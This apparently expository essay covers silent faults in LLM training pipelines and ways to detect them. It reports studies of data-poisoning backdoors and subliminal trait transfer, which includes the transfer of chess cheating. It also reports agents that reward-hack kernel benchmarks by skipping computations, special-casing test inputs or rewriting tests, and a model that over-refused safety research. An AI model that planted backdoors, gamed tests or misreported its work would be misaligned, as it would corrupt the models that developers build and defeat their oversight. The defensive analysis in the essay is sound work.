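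Deduplication removes repeated text. A program that compares only the first 50 words of each example might treat thousands of different refusals as copies, because refusals often begin alike, and the successor would then see very few of them. Counting the removals from each source would reveal this. Missed duplicates tend to do less harm. For example, some of Mellum 2's source documents produced identical sequences when the pipeline split them. The pipeline then sorted all sequences by a hash, a short fingerprint of their contents, which put the copies at roughly the same place in each of the 16 shards (files of prepared data) in a training phase, so the loss dipped 16 times per phase. The developers found no measurable effect on training and left the copies in.

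Synthetic data, which models write, has its own faults when the prompts used to generate it lack variety. One 801 trial model, given only a marker for a new example, wrote an endless series of nearly identical division problems. When asked to recommend a dinner, a model instead wrote a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The team's agents wrote detectors for these patterns, ran them over all 1,053 subsets and traced the matches to the stage that caused them. People decided what to investigate first and whether to approve each fix. This is good evidence that agents can help repair data code as well as break it. However, the method works only after a model has learned the fault, and it finds only faults that appear in response to the prompts someone tries.

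The 801 team also trained on records of agents doing programming tasks. It ran agents on 220,000 tasks, collected about 2 million records and kept 1.1 million. Other agents searched the records for attempts that had passed the tests without solving the task, for instance by rewriting the tests. If an error in the checking code let such records through, the successor would learn the shortcut from thousands of examples. Counting the kept records in which the agent had edited a test file would reveal the error.

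### Turning text into batches

A tokenizer replaces each piece of text with an integer from a fixed list. If an agent updates the tokenizer after the pipeline has tokenized some shards of the data, the old integers may stand for the wrong pieces of text. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) warns in its slides on pretraining that every shard goes stale unless developers pin the tokenizer to one version. Tokenizing 2 trillion tokens again takes a lot of compute, so an agent in a hurry has a reason to keep the old shards. A large mismatch turns the text into nonsense and raises the loss at once, but a mismatch in a few dozen rare tokens might garble the names of some medicines while hardly changing the average loss. Engineers can find either kind by converting a sample of the shards back into text and comparing it with the originals, if the sample contains the affected tokens.

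Packing code joins documents into sequences of equal length. If it leaves out the marker that ends each document, the model learns that one document may continue as another, unrelated one. The number of markers should equal the number of documents. Argonne advises choosing the packing method at the start because it changes the loss. For the same reason, engineers can't directly compare loss curves from before and after a change in packing.

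When a model learns from conversations, developers usually want it to learn the answers and not the users' questions. The code therefore gives each token a mask *m*, which is 1 in the answer and 0 elsewhere:

$$L=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

If an answer has 300 tokens and the last one marks the end of the turn, an indexing error that shifts the mask one place earlier includes the last token of the question and excludes the end marker. The other 299 answer tokens are still included and the loss looks normal, but the model isn't trained on when to stop. A test that counts the end markers with *m* = 1 would reveal the error, because the count would be zero.

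Mixture weights set how much of each batch comes from each source. An agent might read "50% code, 50% conversation" as shares of documents when the designer meant shares of tokens. If a code file averages 3,000 tokens and a conversation 300, code then makes up 91% of the tokens. Counting tokens in the actual batches reveals the error almost immediately, especially if every batch follows the same fixed mixture, as Argonne recommends.

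Those counts don't help when the program correctly applies a badly chosen mixture. Anthropic found that Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, and traced the refusals to an imbalance between its agent safety datasets. The model had learned from the imbalance to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Each example in such a dataset can look harmless, so Anthropic had to establish the cause by showing that the style itself changed the refusal rate.

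In 2021, users of PyTorch, a popular library for training models, discovered that many open-source projects had the same bug in their data loading. PyTorch loaded data with several worker processes, and each worker started as a copy of the main process, including the state of the random-number generator in NumPy, a library for numerical work. All the workers therefore drew the same "random" numbers. Programs used these numbers for augmentation, which means altering examples slightly to give the model more variety, such as changing the volume of a recording. With four workers, four recordings got the same change in volume. The programs still ran, and the effect on the finished model ranged from minimal to severe. A log of the first number each worker drew would have shown four identical values. PyTorch now gives each worker a different seed by default.

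Loader settings can also change the order of the data. *Same model, better performance* (2025), a paper on DNA language models, shows that this order depends on the number of workers and the size of the buffer that holds waiting examples. An agent that adds workers to speed up a job may therefore alter the run without editing any data. Published papers rarely discuss such problems, and Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists late-night debugging of data loaders among the things they leave out.

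Resuming a job is harder still if the number of ranks has changed. The 801 team found that its sampler lost the original order in this case, even when the total batch size stayed the same. A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Sixteen examples are divided into blocks, one per rank, and each step reads four examples in all:

| | Blocks | Examples read in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restart, 4 ranks | 1–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14 |
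| After the restart, 2 ranks | 1–8, 9–16 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15, 16 |

After the restart, each of the two ranks skips the first four examples in its block, because two steps at two examples each would have used them. As a result, the job reads examples 5, 6, 13 and 14 twice and never reads 3, 4, 11 or 12. It still reads sixteen examples in total, so only a list of which examples it read would show the fault.

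### How few documents can implant a backdoor

A deliberate change can be much smaller than most of these errors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models to find out how small. They tried to implant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a certain trigger in the prompt and behave normally otherwise.

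The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Perplexity is high for gibberish.

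With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

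Anthropic, which took part in the work, describes these as simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Gibberish is easy to learn and measure, so the figure of 250 may not apply to more complicated behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

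Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data survives post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. With one type of trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for another type. Both rates rose with model size. After pretraining, the poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% and 58.3% on ordinary benchmarks, so a test of general ability would not have exposed the backdoor.

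However, the 92.7% result took about half a million poisoned documents, not 250. The rate fell to 1.4% in a single run with 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger. Post-training can also remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, deactivated a backdoor planted in fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training had almost no effect on their backdoor. The two teams planted their backdoors at different stages and with different behaviours, which may explain the disagreement.

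Neither Souly and colleagues nor the follow-ups show that a few hundred documents could change the behaviour of a production model. The 801 model alone was trained on more than 100 times as many tokens as Hu and colleagues' models, and production post-training is more extensive. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this. The results do show that a large dataset does not necessarily dilute a small amount of bad data.

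### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader would notice that Souly and colleagues' documents ended in gibberish, but would find nothing suspicious in the training data for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give one copy of a base model, the teacher, some trait. The teacher answers prompts unrelated to the trait, and the researchers discard any answer that might be related to it. They then fine-tune another copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining answers. In the best-known case, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls.

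Some short mathematics helps to explain why the two models need a common starting point. Call the shared weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. For a given prompt, let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

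$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta, \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,|J\Delta|^2 \ge 0$$

For small changes, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the difference in outputs no longer has the form it requires. The calculation also doesn't show how strongly any particular trait will transfer.

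In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student from the same base model improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

More worrying behaviour also passed from teacher models to student models. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on number sequences, answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and none of the prompts with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

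Most of these students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. When the researchers used only text for the French backdoor, they needed 4.5 million number sequences, and the rate peaked at 17%. Several experiments also updated only part of the network, which strengthened the transfer but is not standard practice. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how relevant the effect is to production training. Production datasets are larger and more varied, and may contain material related to the trait, which may or may not strengthen the transfer.

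Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is easy to disrupt. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the trait can disappear if the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) differs between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer depends on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removes the effect. A developer who wants to use this finding needs to know which model wrote each example and which base model that model was built from, because a filter that checks the meaning of the examples can't detect the trait.

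### What reading a sample can find

Many developers read random samples of their data. Imagine that 250 documents out of 10 million are bad and that someone reads 10,000. Each bad document has a chance of one in a thousand of being in the sample, so the probability of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{250}\approx 0.22$$

The reader finds nothing 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a bad document, the reader would need to check about 120,000 documents, which would take a year of full-time work at a minute each. These figures assume that the reader recognizes every bad document. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding one falls from 22% to about 12%. The dataset for Souly and colleagues' largest model would hold about 155 million documents if clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones. In a dataset that size, a sample of 10,000 would contain a bad document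 less than 2% of the time.

Spot checks work much better for common faults than for rare ones. If a bug damages 1% of documents, a sample of 500 will contain at least one damaged document more than 99% of the time. Spot checks are therefore a sensible way to look for broken formatting, but they can easily miss tampering, which may affect only a few documents.

### Manifests, counts and approval

A better defence against small changes is to account for every document. The basic tool is a data manifest, a file that lists every shard with its hash, its number of documents and tokens, and the versions of the code and tokenizer that produced it. For synthetic data, it also names the model that wrote the text. Changing even one bit of a shard changes its cryptographic hash, so the training job can recompute each hash before reading the shard and stop if it differs from the manifest. If the manifest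 is protected by a signature, this check detects any edit made after the pipeline first computed the hash, but not faults that were already in the shard.

For those, engineers compare counts and distributions before and after each stage, and they need to break the totals down by source. Here is the earlier case of a filter that drops refusal examples, with invented numbers:

| | Documents in | Kept by the old filter | Kept by the edited filter |
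|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | 40,000 | 39,200 (98%) | 2,000 (5%) |
| All documents | 10,000,000 | 8,000,000 (80.0%) | 7,962,800 (79.6%) |

The overall rate changes by less than half a percentage point, which nobody would investigate. The rate for refusal examples makes the fault obvious.

A distribution check would miss 250 extra documents, because they change the shares by only 0.0025%. Tracking every document through the pipeline would catch them if they entered partway through. Every document that leaves a stage should have a recorded parent that entered it, and every document that entered should either leave or appear in a list of removals with a reason. A document inserted between stages would fail this check because it has no parent. Poisoned pages from the web would pass it, so the developer has to rely on filters and the choice of sources to keep them out.

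A filter checks only the version of the data it runs on. Anthropic rates its safeguards against data poisoning as weak. It says its data reviews are unlikely to help if someone tampers with a small part of a dataset after filtering, though it thinks its monitoring of agents would be more likely to catch this. Running the filters on the final files, computing the hashes immediately afterwards, and repeating both steps after any edit addresses this problem, but the filters will still miss some things. Anthropic filters fine-tuning data with tools it also uses in its reinforcement learning monitoring. In a test, a main component of that monitoring reliably flagged the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and caught about 90% of the reward hacks.

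The agent that writes the data code should not also approve the dataset. A separate process, with permissions that the agent lacks, can compute the hashes and counts from the stored files instead of accepting the agent's figures. It can then compare them with those of the previous dataset and refer unexplained differences to a person. The 801 team required human approval for fixes, but a reviewer should also see the breakdown by source, because the description "improved filter" alone gives them little to judge.

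Finally, the job should log which examples entered each training step. This takes little storage. Mellum 2's run used about 1.3 billion sequences, and an eight-byte number for each would fill roughly 11 gigabytes. Such a log would have exposed the 801 team's resumption fault at the first step after a restart, and engineers need one to replay a step exactly. If a source later turns out to be bad, they can also use the log to find the step that first used it, and therefore which checkpoints are unaffected.

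## Code that computes and exchanges gradients

A log of which examples entered each step shows whether the right text reached the ranks, but not whether it had the right effect on the weights. That effect also depends on the kernels that compute the gradients, the communication code that combines them and the optimizer that applies them. Many faults in this code are a wrong divisor or a missing term, and an example with four ranks is enough to show them.

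### Three collective operations

Suppose that four ranks hold copies of a model with only four weights, *a* to *d*, and that each rank has computed gradients from its own quarter of the batch:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Rank 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rank 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Rank 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

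All-reduce adds up each column and gives every rank the whole row of sums. Each rank then divides the sums by 4, getting 3 for weight *a*, and all four make the same update.

Reduce-scatter also adds up the columns but gives each rank only part of the result. Ranks 1 to 4 receive 12, 8, 4 and 0, respectively. All-gather does no arithmetic. Each rank sends the piece it holds to all the others, so an all-gather after a reduce-scatter leaves every rank with all four sums, the same result as an all-reduce. Large runs often run the optimizer between the two operations. Each rank updates only the weight whose sum it holds, and the all-gather then distributes the new weights. This saves memory because each rank stores Adam's running averages for only a quarter of the weights.

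Engineers can test these operations with numbers chosen to show what went wrong. If four ranks contribute 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the sum should be 1,111. A result of 1,011 means that the rank contributing 100 is missing, and 1,211 means that the code counted it twice. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate training code. The system requires every collective operation to match a known result exactly on every rank. The comparison needs no tolerance because 32-bit arithmetic adds whole numbers of this size without rounding.

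### A wrong divisor and a lost rank

Now suppose the program divides the sums by 8 instead of 4. An agent could easily make this mistake, because engineers often spread each copy of a large model over several chips. Eight ranks may then hold only four copies and read only four different shares of the data. Code that divides by the number of ranks would compute a gradient of 1.5 for weight *a* instead of 3, and halve every other gradient too.

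In plain gradient descent this would have the same effect as halving the learning rate. Adam hides most of it. At each step Adam updates its two running averages for a weight and then moves the weight:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training, which doesn't affect the argument.) If a fault multiplies every gradient by *c*, then *m* becomes *cm* and *v* becomes *c*²*v*, so the step is proportional to

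$$\frac{c\,m}{c\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/c}$$

The factor *c* cancels except in the last term, where halving the gradients has the same effect as doubling ε. For a weight whose gradients are around 10⁻⁵, the step shrinks by about a tenth of a percent. But if the gradients are around 10⁻⁸, as they may be for weights used only for rare tokens, the step falls from 1/2 to 1/3 of the learning rate, which would hardly change the average loss.

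The fault also affects gradient clipping, which limits the influence of an unusual batch. The program computes the norm of the average gradient (the square root of the sum of its squares over all weights) and scales the gradient down if the norm exceeds a threshold. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on a large multilingual model, gives a threshold of 1.0. The faulty code halves the gradients, which doubles the effective threshold. If ordinary steps have a norm of 0.4 and one bad batch has a norm of 1.8, correct code cuts the bad gradient to 1.0, or 2.5 times the ordinary size. The faulty code measures 0.2 and 0.9, clips nothing, and lets through a gradient 4.5 times the ordinary size. *OPT* (2022), which describes Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, reports that lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training made the run more stable.

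A fault that enters partway through a run also temporarily distorts the step size. With common settings, *m* adapts to the new scale within tens of steps, while *v* may take a thousand, so steps are too small for a while after the gradients halve and too large for a while after somebody corrects the divisor. The logged gradient norm would drop by half when the fault enters. If the fault was there from the start, nobody would know what norm to expect, so the test with known numbers is more useful.

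Losing a rank, by contrast, changes the gradients unevenly and leaves that rank's data out of the step. If rank 4's gradients go missing and the program still divides by 4, weight *a* again gets 1.5, so checking that weight alone would not distinguish the two faults. But *b* gets 1.5 instead of 2, *c* gets 1.5 instead of 1, and *d* correctly stays at 0. Adam cannot cancel these errors because they don't share a single scaling factor.

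Some faults produce wrong gradients for only some of a model's weights. In one framework that Wen and colleagues tested, some normalization weights of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient, because the code took gradients it had already summed and summed them again over eight ranks. Adam would cancel most of that factor in the updates to those weights. But the inflated gradients also increase the overall gradient norm, so clipping could shrink the updates to all the other weights.

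Even a correct update can fail to change the weights. Many runs use BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if a program changes a weight stored in this format by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value. Wen and colleagues found this fault in a setting where 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not, although the loss looked normal. Counting the weights that change in a step reveals the fault, and keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer prevents it.

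### Gradient accumulation

When a batch is too large for a chip's memory, the program splits it into smaller pieces called micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding. In October 2024, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reported that several widely used libraries implemented it incorrectly. One was Hugging Face's Transformers, whose developers released a fix within days.

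The fault was an average of averages. Suppose that one micro-batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct mean over all the tokens is

$$\frac{100\times 2.0+900\times 1.0}{1000}=1.1$$

The faulty code averaged the two means and got 1.5. This gave each token in the short micro-batch a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/1800, instead of the correct 1/1000 for every token. Tokens in the short micro-batch therefore counted nine times as much as those in the long one.

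Adam does not cancel this error, because the error changes how much the tokens count relative to one another. A model trained this way learns too much from short answers and too little from long ones. If its refusals are mostly a sentence long and its helpful answers are about a page long, it might end up refusing too often, and engineers would probably look for the cause in the data.

Averaging the mean losses of micro-batches is correct only if each micro-batch has the same number of unmasked tokens. This is normally true in pretraining, where packing code fills every sequence to the same length. The fault appears mainly in fine-tuning, where the loss mask leaves a different number of tokens in each micro-batch. A test that uses only full sequences will miss the fault. A better test compares the gradients from processing the same 1,000 tokens as a single batch and as micro-batches of 100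 and 900. The same mistake can occur between ranks, when code averages each rank's mean loss but the ranks have different numbers of unmasked tokens. Amazon's system checks for both cases by recomputing the loss over all unmasked tokens across ranks and micro-batches.

### Replicated weights that drifted apart

BLOOM, the model with the clipping threshold of 1.0, has 176 billion parameters. The BigScience research project trained it on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes how the project divided the work. Several copies of the model processed different data and synchronized at the end of every step (data parallelism). Each copy was split across several GPUs, with each GPU holding a slice of every large matrix (tensor parallelism). Slicing the small weights of the normalization layers would save almost no memory, so each GPU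 keeps a full set of them, and these sets should always be equal.

During BLOOM's training, copies of the same weights on different GPUs drifted apart. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the drift to a gradient-clipping bug in the DeepSpeed optimizer that BLOOM used. Clipping can separate two copies if, for example, two GPUs hold the same weight, 0.500, and compute the same gradient, 2, but only one clips it to 1. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the unclipped copy becomes 0.480 and the clipped copy becomes 0.490. If all later updates are equal, the 0.010 gap remains.

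During BLOOM's training, copies of the same normalization weights drifted apart across slices of the model, but the loss curve looked healthy throughout. A running job always uses the same copy in the same place, so the slices around it can adapt to its values. The problem appears when engineers merge the slices into a single model file, which has room for only one copy of each normalization weight. Whichever copy they keep is wrong for the slices that trained with another one. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice the drift, which had made the checkpoints invalid, and four more to diagnose and fix it.

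Comparing the copies would have shown the difference at the step where it first arose. Each GPU can compute a short fingerprint of its normalization weights and share it through an all-gather, which adds almost no overhead. Monitoring tools can now do this comparison automatically during a run.

### How well agents write communication code

Communication code is harder to write than most kernels because several chips have to coordinate. *CommBench* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested seven models on 101 tasks that included collective operations, transfers between two chips and kernels that compute while they communicate. Each model filled in the missing parts of a program, which was then run on real clusters of NVIDIA and AMD chips. The table gives the results for one attempt per task, where "fast" means at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version.

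| Model | Correct | Correct and fast | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 30.7% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 25.7% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 20.8% | $0.21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.7% | 18.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.7% | 17.8% | $0.63 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.7% | 15.8% | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.8% | 12.9% | $0.02 |

Results from a single attempt understate what an agent can do, since an agent compiles its code, reads the errors and tries again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20 tasks with one attempt and 42 with five attempts and feedback. When the researchers let Gemini and Claude spend about as much as GPT-5.5 had, Gemini solved 66.3% of the tasks and Claude 61.4%, and their code was on average slightly faster than the experts'. Developers have also released stronger models since, so the table is better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what agents can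 do now.

Many of the failures would have done no harm in a training run because the code did not compile. Models often invented functions that did not exist, especially for specialized libraries. The errors were more worrying in one synchronization task, where part of a GPU had to wait for another part to write data. GPT-5.5's program waited forever. Gemini's stopped waiting after a limit and read memory that nothing had written to yet. In a training run, a kernel like Gemini's could feed leftover numbers into the gradient, perhaps only on the rare occasions when one part of the chip ran late.

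CUCo (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system from the University of Texas at Austin, reduces such errors by making a program correct before trying to make it fast. The first of its two agents rewrites an ordinary program so that the GPU itself starts the communication, using the most cautious settings, and revises it until it passes verification. This agent also marks which parts of the program may change, excluding the setup and verification code. The second agent starts from the verified program and evolves faster variants. Each variant must compile and produce the right numbers before CUCo measures its speed.

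On four workloads, CUCo cut running time by 5.3% to 36.2%. Model usage cost about $5 to $11 per workload. For one layer of the DeepSeek-V3 model, the data transfers in CUCo's code took about twice as long as those of an expert-written library, but the code ran them during other calculations and finished 12% sooner overall. When the researchers removed the first agent, the first five generations of variants all failed, which used up a quarter of the search budget, and the best final score was 2.5% lower. The verified seed therefore mostly saved effort in this experiment. Its main benefit for integrity is that it gives engineers a simple, correct version to compare every later variant with. A comparison can still miss a timing error that occurs once in ten thousand runs, so engineers should repeat each comparison many times and under heavy load.

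### Reward hacking in kernel tuning

*Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes how most kernel-tuning agents, like AlphaEvolve, improve a kernel through repeated trials. The score usually depends on speed, provided the kernel passes a correctness test. The fastest kernel is one that skips the computation, so any gap in the test invites reward hacking.

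The best-known early case came in February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer and reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that some of these results were false and that one kernel was slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. One such flaw occurs when the reference implementation's answer is still in memory as the new kernel runs, so a kernel that writes nothing can appear to return the right result. Filling the output memory with an invalid value before each test exposes such a kernel, because the invalid value is still there afterwards.

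Models in 2026 still write kernels that exploit gaps in a benchmark's tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 250 kernel problems from a standard benchmark. One problem asked for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, but all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged when the input had the same dimensions as the test inputs, and computed ReLU properly otherwise. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speed-up. Repeating the test with the signs of the inputs reversed exposed the shortcut.

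That kernel would be harmless in a model whose data had other dimensions. But engineers normally tune a kernel for the dimensions of the model they are about to train, so the shortcut would run at every training step.

The researchers added three versions of each input: negated, three times as large and one hundredth as large. For 14% of the problems, at least one model had a kernel that passed the original test and failed one of these. The figure includes honest errors, so it isn't a rate of cheating. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel passed on inputs between 0 and 1 but failed on inputs three times as large. It calculated the variance of its inputs as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically correct, but it loses precision when the two terms are nearly equal. For the inputs 10,000 and 10,001, the variance is 0.25 and both terms are about 100 million.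 At that size, a 32-bit floating-point number can represent only every eighth whole number, so the computed variance is 0 or another multiple of 8.

Zhang and colleagues then had two language models review the 453 kernels that passed every test and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and people judged four of these to be real hacks. The tests had evidently removed most of the hacks, although the count excludes any hack that only one model flagged. When the researchers regenerated the four kernels with prompts that did not reveal the test inputs, the hacks disappeared.

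Other hacks fake the use of a new kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types from reinforcement learning, including a kernel that the program never calls and one whose result it ignores. The program gets its answer from the standard library instead, so a person who used the code would lose speed but not accuracy. Such a hack does more damage in reinforcement learning, because the model is rewarded for cheating and learns to do it. The model's developers therefore looked for hacks by tracing which code the program could reach and by having a language model judge the code.

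*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) replaced each kernel with one that did nothing and ran the program again. If the output stayed the same, the kernel had not produced it. Together with a scan of the source code and a record of what the chip executed, this check caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per problem and 30 when they had five. On the same benchmark, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 87% of 210 operations, compared with 41% for the same model in a single attempt.

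### Testing against a reference implementation

Tests of the model alone miss most faults of the kinds described here. *Training with Confidence* came with a public set of 18 silent training errors, and *torchtest2* (2026) reports that a tool that examines only the model cannot detect 15 of them. Those 15 were in the training loop, the data loading, the communication between ranks or the underlying libraries. Engineers therefore need to compare a whole training step with a trusted version.

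*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for training that runs on several chips. The tool gives a simple single-chip program and the distributed program the same starting weights and data, runs one step of each, and compares the results of every layer. To locate a fault, it gives each layer the same correct input in both programs, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next. In one case, the loss curves with and without a fault took 4,000 steps, or almost seven hours, to differ by 3%. The tool found the fault in 54 seconds. It also detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's training software. Two of the known bugs scaled the loss incorrectly, and one of the new ones left normalization weights unsynchronized, much as in BLOOM.

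Comparing the fast version with a reference cannot reveal bugs in code that the two share. For a very new model, there may be no independent version at all, which is why Wen and colleagues could not judge the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In September and October 2026, they found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of these were silent. Checks that compared one part of training with a reference found 29 of the silent ones first. At least 16 were in runs that had passed a separate check for stable training.

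Random test inputs catch most large errors, but they rarely cover special cases. A test set should also contain zeros, negative numbers, very large and very small values, single-token documents, and lengths that aren't multiples of the kernel's block size.

**Tolerances.** Because of rounding, two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, so a test needs a tolerance loose enough to accept good kernels but tight enough to reject bad ones. In theory, rounding errors in a sum of *N* terms grow roughly as ε√*N*, where ε now stands for the relative rounding error of one operation, and this gives a starting point for the tolerance. For 100 million terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the estimate is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 10,000, or 0.0006. Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001.

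Measuring the noise is more reliable for a whole model. TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with inputs changed by about one rounding error, and uses the difference between the two runs to set a threshold for each layer. Wen and colleagues instead compute the relative error of the gradient for each group of layers,

$$s=\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

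and fail a group if *s* is more than four times the noise. As the noise they take either the difference between two runs of the same code or the difference between the reference's 16-bit and 32-bit results, whichever is larger. Correct code stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, and steps with known faults that failed were at 4.35 or more. A limit of 4 fits between these, but with so little room that a slightly milder fault would pass. Separate limits for each group matter too. If the normalization weights account for 1% of the gradient's norm, doubling their gradients changes the overall error by only about 1%.

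A tolerance should also account for the direction of errors. A kernel whose results are always 0.05% too large passes a tolerance of 0.1%, but its errors accumulate over a run. Averaging the signed errors of a million outputs reveals the bias, because independent rounding errors shrink a thousandfold in the average while the constant 0.05% remains.

**Gradient checks.** The backward part of a kernel, which computes the gradient, can be wrong even when the forward part is right. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a 450-million-parameter model whose loss and gradient norm were normal through 25 billion tokens of training. By 30 billion tokens, the gradient norm had passed 10 and the loss was getting worse. The cause was a numerical error in the backward part of a FlashAttention kernel. The error increased some of the model's internal values, which in turn made the error worse.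 Comparing the kernel's forward output with a reference would not have detected it.

The classic check compares the gradient with the measured slope of the loss. Engineers pick a random direction *u*, move all the weights a small distance *h* along it in both senses, and test whether

$$\frac{L(\theta+hu)-L(\theta-hu)}{2h}\approx g\cdot u$$

For the function θ³ at θ = 2, the true slope is 12, and the estimate with *h* = 0.01 is 12.0001. One random direction tests all the weights together, but catching a small error in a few of them may take several directions or a separate test. The check needs high precision because neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 2 are about 0.016 apart, so rounding could erase the difference between the two losses. Engineers therefore confirm a reference gradient in 64-bit arithmetic and compare the fast kernel's gradient with it. They should also test with weights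 from late in a run, since the attention error was small at the start.

Tests should use **several rank counts**, because the same batch should give the same gradient, within rounding, on one, two, three, four or eight ranks. A test on one rank can't find a communication fault, and testing only powers of two can miss mistakes in how the code handles a remainder. Tests should also vary how the work is split across the ranks. For example, code that averages gradients by dividing by the number of ranks is correct when eight ranks hold eight copies of the model, but wrong when they hold four. Jiang, Fu and colleagues found their three new bugs by trying many combinations of ways to split the work.

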